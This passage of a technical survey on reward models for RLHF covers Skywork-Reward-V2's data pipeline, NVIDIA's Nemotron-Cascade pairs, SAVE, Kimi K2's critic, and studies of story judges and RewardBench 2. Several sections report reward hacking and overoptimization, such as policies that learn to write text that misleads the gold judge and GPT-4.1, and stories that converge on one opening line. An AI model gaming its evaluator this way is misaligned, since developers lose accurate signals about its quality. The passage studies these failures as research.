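Skywork trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs it kept and tested them on seven public benchmarks. For an experimental version, it added pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, with their labels reversed. The right-hand column of the table shows accuracy on PPE Preference, a benchmark of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Evaluator | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Human votes |
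|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, based on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.1% | 62.2% |
| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| The same, with reversed pairs added | 8 billion | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| The labelling models, voting together | – | 86.0% | 75.7% |

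These gains are large for a reward model of the same size built on the same base model. The 8-billion-parameter model also did about as well as the whole group of models that supplied its labels, at a small fraction of their running cost.

On most of the benchmarks, the correct answers come from automatic checks or from models, so high scores don't necessarily mean close agreement with people. Skywork also tested the reward model on a private set of human judgments. It agreed with 81.2% of them, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 34.4 after training with an older Skywork reward model more than three times the size, and 40.9 after training with the new one.

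The benchmarks also show roughly how useful the older public sets are by themselves. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2%, and one trained only on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6%. Training on all the popular public sets together gave an average of 68.9%, slightly less than the best single mixture. A model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons averaged 44.8% and scored 41.9% on the newer Chatbot Arena votes, which is worse than guessing. That low score probably reflects a different standard more than bad labelling, because Anthropic's labels reward caution, while people voting in Chatbot Arena mostly want an answer. Training on 100,000 older Chatbot Arena votes gave the best score of any public set on the newer votes, 69.4%, but an average of only 61.7%.

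### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues reran the first stage with the same pairs but without human guidance. A reward model and the language models did the filtering, and the language models got no human examples. These are the average benchmark scores after eight rounds, from an earlier version of the data:

| How Skywork treated the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Kept all the original labels | 72.2 |
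| Models filtered the pairs | 74.2 |
| Models filtered the pairs and reversed wrong labels | 74.5 |
| People and guided models filtered the pairs | 79.0 |
| People and guided models filtered the pairs and reversed wrong labels | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points with filtering alone and 8.5 points when the team also reversed labels. These figures may understate its effect, because the run without guidance used pairs that the full pipeline had collected, many of them chosen by looking for disagreements with people.

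A smaller experiment on the first round had similar results. Filtering by language models alone raised the seed reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them unaided.

But it matters how the people worked. In another test, the same annotators labelled three comparable groups of pairs under different conditions:

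| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The model-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Search engines and language models as well | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Annotators who saw only the two responses, as most earlier labellers did, improved the reward model by 0.4 points. That gain is doubtful, because reward models trained on the three groups already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Most of the benefit came from people working with models and search tools. The result supports including human judgment in the process, but it doesn't support assuming that a quick human choice is better than a model's.

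The strongest evidence for the human-verified set comes from the second stage. Skywork had people check random samples of the pairs that its filters had kept and the pairs whose labels its filters had reversed:

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
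| Gold model, trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model combined | 86% | 92% |

The gold model did better than the best first-stage model, even though the first-stage model could draw on many more model labels. If the people checking the samples followed the same rules as the original annotators, the gold model had an advantage. Still, the gap suggests that the guided models had not fully learned the standard in the human examples.

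### NVIDIA's mixture of human and constructed pairs

NVIDIA relied much more directly on old human comparisons in late 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, and 36,000 from HelpSteer3 after the team removed ties. The rest included pairs NVIDIA had made with two versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open language model.

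No person or judge had to choose a winner in these pairs. The preferred response was the weaker version of DeepSeek-V3's answer to the original prompt, and the rejected response was the stronger version's answer to a slightly altered, off-topic prompt. For example, if a user asks how to store fresh basil, the rejected response might be a polished guide to growing it. A reward model that relies on fluent style will choose wrongly, so the pair trains it to favor responses that answer the question. The team also tried asking strong models for answers with subtle errors, but this did not work.

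This technique can supply examples of a fault missing from old comparisons, but only if the developer already knows about the fault and can produce it on demand. NVIDIA's ablations of the reward model vary its size and starting checkpoint, so they don't measure how much the constructed pairs contributed.

The policies came from Qwen3 base models and could write long reasoning before their answers. The reward model had not been trained on such reasoning, so the team removed the reasoning and scored only the final answer. If a policy reached the length limit while still reasoning, the reward model scored the unfinished text, usually low, which helped discourage rambling.

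The reward model's limits also restricted the choice of prompts. Training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the preference data, so the team trained the policies on a subset of the prompts that the reward model had already seen. The team also left out mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered scores on a mathematics competition by 2%.

Within these limits, the old labels were still useful. With this reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark that a model judges. But its score on a test of following exact instructions, such as word limits, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. NVIDIA attributes the drop partly to a conflict between what people prefer and what a strict checker accepts, and it reversed the drop in a later stage with automatic checks.

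### Updating the evaluator without new preferences

Both companies finished the reward model before training a policy, so the policy's responses could still become different from the labelled ones. Two other designs keep updating the evaluator on the policy's latest responses, each using a different substitute for human choices.

SAVE, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, uses the reward model's own scores. (This is Xiaobo Wang of the University of Science and Technology of China, not the Wang of NVIDIA's paper.) An extra part of the reward model learns to predict $v(x)$, the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$. Each new response then gets an advantage,

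$$a(x,y) = r(x,y) - v(x).$$

Training raises the scores of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the scores of those with a negative one. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −1.4, and the predicted average is 0.3. Their advantages are 1.7, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.7. Early in training, SAVE ignores responses close to the average, so it might use only the first and last. It includes closer responses later.

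If the response that scored 2.0 is padded and the reward model overrates padding, SAVE will raise its score further. Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that policy training leads to responses on which the reward model makes larger errors, and that these responses are informative for training. But SAVE's only information about which response is better comes from the scores that contain those errors. MetaRM, described in the previous section, also spread out the scores of new responses, but it kept checking the reward model against old human comparisons, which SAVE doesn't use once its loop begins.

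The results are modest. Starting from the 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, SAVE raised the average on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 with one policy and 76.7 with another. Further training on stored UltraFeedback pairs gave an average of 76.4. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 68.6% with the first policy and fell to 67.5% with the second. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 51.7% with the original. A model judged those comparisons, and the team lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

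SAVE was much less stable when the team replaced the predicted average with the actual average of each group of responses, and the benchmark score fell to about 69. Some responses in a group almost always score above the actual average and others below it, even if all are equally good. When the average is predicted, a whole group can fall on one side of it, and SAVE then discards the group. That may explain the difference, and it suggests that SAVE depends heavily on recognizing when there is nothing to learn from a group.

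Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a critic, a version of the language model that compares the policy's answers against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the policy also works on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. Moonshot updates the critic using the policy's latest attempts at these tasks, so the critic gets outside information from the check results, which replace a person's choices.

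This signal can correct the critic in ways that SAVE's can't. If a policy learns to present wrong proofs confidently and the critic starts to favour them, failed checks will count against them. The hope is that better judgment on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. It may for accuracy or sound reasoning, but a passing test doesn't show whether a story is moving or a condolence letter has the right tone.

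### When gains on familiar data don't transfer

Model labels can also look better than they are if a developer tests them only on familiar data. May 2026 experiments by Le and colleagues show how this happens. For each preference set, they trained a small model on half of the data with the original labels, then had it give a probability for each choice in the other half. They trained a larger model only on those probabilities.

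The study covered three sets about helpfulness (Anthropic's, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). It used a 1-billion-parameter Llama to teach an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to teach an 8-billion-parameter one. It then tested each student on pairs from its own set and from the other two sets in the same category, which the student had not been trained on. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4 rather than humans.

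Besides plain training on the small model's labels, Le and colleagues tried a method that encourages confident predictions, a method in which the larger model writes reasons for the small one to consider, and their own method, ANCHOR. ANCHOR adds a penalty when the student's internal representations of a response move far from those of the original pretrained model. The table gives examples of how far the student's accuracy rose above or fell below its teacher's:

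| Student and training set | Method | Same set | A different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Anthropic harmlessness | Confident predictions | +3.3 points | −0.3 on RAIL |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Plain | +1.7 | +0.6 on Anthropic helpfulness |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Confident predictions | −2.1 | +8.1 on Anthropic helpfulness |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | +3.6 | +8.2 on Anthropic helpfulness |
| Qwen3, HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | +0.3 | −2.6 on Anthropic helpfulness |

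The smallest differences could be chance, but the pattern is clear enough. A student could beat its teacher on familiar pairs without improving elsewhere, or do much better elsewhere despite losing to its teacher on familiar pairs. A developer who extends an old human set with model labels and tests on held-out pairs from that set could therefore pick the wrong method.

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. On unfamiliar sets, it cut the extra loss from using the small model's labels to 0.23 points but left the much larger loss that appears even with the original labels.

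### Consistent labels and shared errors

Consistency is one of the better arguments for model labels. Skywork had several kinds of labeller judge its gold pairs again and measured how often they matched the verified choices:

| Labeller | Pairs with an objective answer | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
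| Models with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

Guided models reproduced the verified choices better than unaided people did. This comparison probably exaggerates the models' advantage, because annotators had used language models to produce those choices. The figures measure how well each labeller applied Skywork's rules, which isn't quite the same as how well it predicted what users would like. Consistent rules are still valuable for training a reward model. Liu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting.

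More data helped only when the labels were good. Adding 12 million unfiltered public pairs to Skywork's seed set produced almost no improvement. With the pipeline's labels, 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, and scores kept rising as the team added more.

The main argument against model labels is that models tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right 84% of the time when they agree. Skywork's two older reward models separately agreed with people on 69% and 72% of kept labels, and on 71% when the team combined them. These rates also depend on how many of the original labels were right, but the fact that combining the models didn't improve agreement suggests that they shared most of their errors. They came from the same developer and probably shared much of their training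 data.

The same problem affects the wider field. Of the 20 highest-scoring open reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, 16 used the same base model or very similar data. SAVE began with a Skywork reward model, and several experiments in earlier sections used one in place of human judges. An error in these models could therefore affect many published results.

Human checks are also scarcest where models are least reliable. Skywork's annotators gave priority to pairs with objective answers and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Creative writing made up about 4% of the data and role-playing less than 0.4%, while requests for information and coding made up 73%. On subjective pairs, models without guidance matched only 63% of the verified choices. The check on the second stage averages agreement over all kinds of task, so low agreement on creative writing would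 hardly affect the result.

Some of this evidence may soon be out of date. Skywork's labelling models came from 2024 and 2025, and the team couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models on the whole collection. Later models might need fewer human examples to label objective questions well. This is less clear for matters of taste, where a more capable model can still choose responses that most people wouldn't.

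Skywork and NVIDIA disclose more about their mixtures than most developers, but neither gives a full breakdown. According to NVIDIA's published counts, people labelled at least 46,000 of its 82,000 pairs, or 56%. At Skywork, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs for a final set of 26 million, a ratio of less than 2%. The two reward models still scored almost the same on RewardBench, 95.2% for NVIDIA's and 96.4% for Skywork's much smaller one. These scores are little help in choosing between the mixtures, because Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score did not always train the best policy.

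## A judge trained on human votes and used on later outputs

Creative writing is a good place to study why a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a well-trained policy, since developers have no automatic check for stories. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed one set of old human choices through two generations of judges and into the training of new policies. (A generative reward model is a judge that developers have trained on preference data.)

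### Four links between the votes and the policy

The human choices are votes from a Reddit forum where people post short stories in answer to a prompt. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into 43,827 training pairs. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, but no reader had to compare them directly. Each story has at least 10 votes, and the two totals differ by at least 25%. The winner is always the more recent story, so it can't have won just by collecting votes for longer. The team also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Most of the stories date from 2014 to 2022.

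Raychev and colleagues built a chain on these pairs:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trains on 21,000 of the pairs and becomes the gold judge.
2. The gold judge relabels about 21,800 other pairs, and smaller judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, train on its choices.
3. A policy with up to 8 billion parameters writes two new stories for a prompt, and one of the smaller judges compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped.
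4. The policy trains on the labelled pair with the DPO loss, then writes new pairs for the next step. This is online DPO, and the main runs lasted about 460 steps.

The votes are the only human judgments in the chain, and all of them concern stories that people wrote.

| Link | What the study measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Votes train the gold judge | 79% agreement with the votes on 1,000 held-out pairs | Agreement with people on a policy's later stories |
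| The gold judge trains smaller judges | Agreement with the gold judge on the same 1,000 pairs, 83% for one 4B judge | How much of the readers' taste survives the second copy |
| A smaller judge labels new stories | The judge's overall rating of the policy during training | Its agreement with the gold judge, or with people, on individual pairs |
| The policy learns from the labels | The gold judge's rating of the policy every 10 steps | Whether people liked the later stories more |

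Errors can build up along the chain. If the gold judge matches the votes 79% of the time, the 4B judge matches the gold judge 83% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the 4B judge will match the votes about 69% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the 4B judge probably disagrees with the gold judge most often on close pairs, where the gold judge was often wrong.

*LitBench* gives some evidence about the unknown in the first row, which matters most. Fein and colleagues trained a reward model that picked the story with more votes in 78% of held-out Reddit pairs. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. People chose the higher-scored story only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 should have been easy to tell apart. An earlier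 version of *LitBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, did no better than chance on the new stories, after scoring 73% on the Reddit pairs.

Part of the drop is probably unrelated to who wrote the stories. A vote total averages the tastes of many readers, while the 56.4% is based on individual choices, which vary more. The paid readers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's users. Still, the judge's 79% on old pairs is a poor basis for expecting a similar score on a policy's new stories.

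### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of small judge. A direct judge answers "A" or "B" immediately and is trained to imitate the gold judge's answers. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before answering and is trained by reinforcement learning, rewarded for each correct verdict. At every size, reasoning judges matched the gold judge on the fixed pairs more often than direct judges did.

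LitBench had found the opposite, with reasoning lowering accuracy from 78% to 72%, but its judges learned by copying explanations from GPT-4.1. Copying also worked badly for Raychev and colleagues, whose 4B judge reached 64.7% by imitating a larger model's reasoning, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

To compare the policies, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each saved version of a policy is a player, and a judge decides which of two players wrote the better story. The ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$ are then chosen to fit the results through

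$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Ratings are comparable only among players rated together by the same judge. For example, a 4B policy trained by a 4B direct judge peaks at 961 in one group of players and at 1,488 in another.

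The table shows how far the policy trained by a direct judge peaked above the one trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, with the gold judge deciding every match:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
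| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with the less accurate kind of judge were rated higher in seven of eight settings. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of matches. The intervals account for chance in the stored matches but not for differences between training runs, and each row compares only one run of each kind. If both kinds of judge were equally likely to produce the higher-rated policy in each setting, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only suggestive.

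The gold rating of the 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, in a group that also included policies trained by off-the-shelf judges. Over the same steps, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories 85% of the time, while the training judge would prefer the later version's 72% of the time. This is overoptimization again, with a judge that reads both stories together. Munos and colleagues expected models of that kind to depend less on who wrote the training data, but this judge's ratings still diverged from the gold judge's.

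Single ratings are noisy, however. The rating of a policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge jumped from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460, which moved it from far behind the policy with the trained judge to slightly ahead. The average over all eight settings is more reliable. On average, policies lost 60 points from peak to final step with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

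Larger policies also peaked earlier in training. With the 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly changed where the gold score peaked, though they measured distance from the starting policy instead of training steps. If the newer pattern holds, a judge built on old votes will become unreliable sooner when a developer uses it on a stronger model.

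A larger judge can offset some of this. With a 4B policy and direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the five best versions from each run had average ratings of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630 respectively. All three judges were trained on the same relabelled stories, so the improvement needed no new votes.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

Suppose that in 5% of the stored pairs, the worse story ends with a moral and the better one doesn't. One judge always picks the story with the moral in these pairs but gets 90% of the other pairs right, so it scores 85.5% overall. A second judge gets 80% of all pairs right and makes its mistakes at random, so the first looks better on the fixed set.

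Suppose a policy trains on the first judge's choices. This judge always picks the story with a moral, so the policy adds morals to more of its stories. Once half of the new pairs contain a story with a moral and a better one without, the first judge is right only 45% of the time. The second judge is still right 80% of the time, and its scattered mistakes don't push a policy trained on its choices in any one direction.

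Raychev and colleagues make the same point with the DPO loss. If $\Delta$ is the policy's margin for the response that the gold judge prefers, a wrong label changes the gradient of the loss by $\beta\nabla\Delta$. The size and direction of that change depend on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can train a policy very differently. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it in their runs.

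*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight wrong rankings by their likely harm in training. Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, though some do no harm and a few even help. The weighted versions usually predicted the results of RLHF better, but the link was still weak in some cases.

The clearest evidence that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy comes from a smaller experiment by Raychev and colleagues. They saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of the fixed pairs, and the version from step 300 on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Both versions reasoned before answering and learned in the same way, so differences in reasoning or training method can't explain the result. However,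 the result rests on single runs.

### How much depends on the gold judge

The main comparison has two weaknesses that more runs would not fix. The direct and reasoning judges differed in how they were trained as well as how they answered, so the study can't show whether reasoning itself caused the worse results. The ranking also depends on one gold judge, itself a direct judge from the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges may revert to their original models' preferences when stories look unfamiliar. The gold judge and the small direct judges could then agree about new stories for reasons unrelated to readers' votes.

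The researchers checked part of this with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which compared the top-rated stories from both kinds of training on 40 prompts per judge size. It preferred the story from the direct judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons when training used 4B judges and in 25 of 40 when it used 14B judges. The total is 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%, and they call the result inconclusive.

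This comparison doesn't settle which kind of judge is better, but it does cast doubt on the size of the gold judge's gaps. Leads of 135 and 269 points imply wins in about 27 and 33 of 40 cases, or 60 of 80 in total, and the second judge awarded far fewer. Picking each policy's highest rating probably exaggerated the gaps somewhat, and the second judge also followed different instructions.

The stories give another reason for doubt. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories from the version of the policy that the gold judge rated highest began with the same line. Pairwise votes on stories written by thousands of people contain little to discourage such repetition, since no single author filled the forum with stories that opened the same way.

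A study with a different gold judge reached the opposite ranking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; this is Yixin Liu of Yale, not the Liu of Skywork's paper) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. After training, direct and reasoning judges were much closer in accuracy on the fixed set. But policies trained with direct judges overoptimized, while those trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores.

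The difference may come from the reasoning judges' training data. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained their judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and found this essential. The gold judge for the Reddit stories gave only verdicts, so the judges trained on them had to develop their own reasoning.

The policies got these high scores by learning to write text that misled the gold judge instead of answering well. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark. On that benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using GPT-4.1 as a second judge would therefore not have exposed this policy.

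### When a benchmark predicts the result of training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly when accuracy on fixed responses is useful. Their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The team scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

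Reinforcement learning gave different results. The team used it to train an open model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, trained on Tulu's preference data, some with Skywork's added | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones built on the Tulu model | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
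| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on the Tulu model, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

A very low score was a sign of bad results. Above about 50, a higher score made almost no difference as long as the reward model and policy were closely related. The three reward models with the highest scores improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, because they came from another line of models. They were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses, so they weren't poor reward models in general.

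Much of the contrast is probably due to how far each method moves the distribution of responses from the original policy. Choosing the best of 16 moves it only 1.8 nats, by the formula in Gao and colleagues' experiments, while reinforcement learning can keep moving it towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

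The two lines of models were fairly similar. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same Llama base model, and the team tested only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer. A developer who moves to an unrelated base model might see a larger loss, but this experiment doesn't measure that. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, which may partly explain the loss.

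They advise copying the recipe of a successful reward model rather than the finished model. A developer with old comparisons would therefore keep the data but train a new reward model, starting from a model in the new policy's own lineage. The Tulu data suits this approach unusually well because it includes responses from the policy's starting model. However, GPT-4o labeled the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well old human labels would work.

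### Checking with people on current stories

Pairs held out from an old dataset can show whether a judge has learned the old choices, but not whether those choices still help with newer outputs. The gold judge's 79% on such pairs would be the same however good or bad the policy's stories were at step 460. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook from August, recommends human judgments of the final system, along with safety tests and prompts designed to make it fail.

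Such a check can be small. A team could test whether the policy with the reasoning judge really got worse after step 320 by showing people unlabelled stories from steps 320 and 460 in random order. If readers agreed with the gold judge, about 34 of 40 comparisons would favour the earlier version. Reading for 40 comparisons would take around three hours at LitBench's average of 550 words a story. Detecting a milder preference, such as 60% to 40%, would take about 200 comparisons and 15 hours.

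The team could also use the same answers to measure how often each judge agrees with people on current stories, the figure missing from the first link of the chain. If agreement is still high, the old votes are probably still a useful guide. If it has dropped towards 50%, the team should stop training against that judge, even if it does well on the old pairs.

People can miss faults too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that training and testing will tend to fail together when both rely on human approval. A reader who likes a slick ending in the training data will probably like it in the test as well. Readers who compare one pair at a time would also miss the repeated opening line, since they have no reason to object to it the first time. Some readers should therefore read ten or twenty stories from the same policy in one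 sitting.
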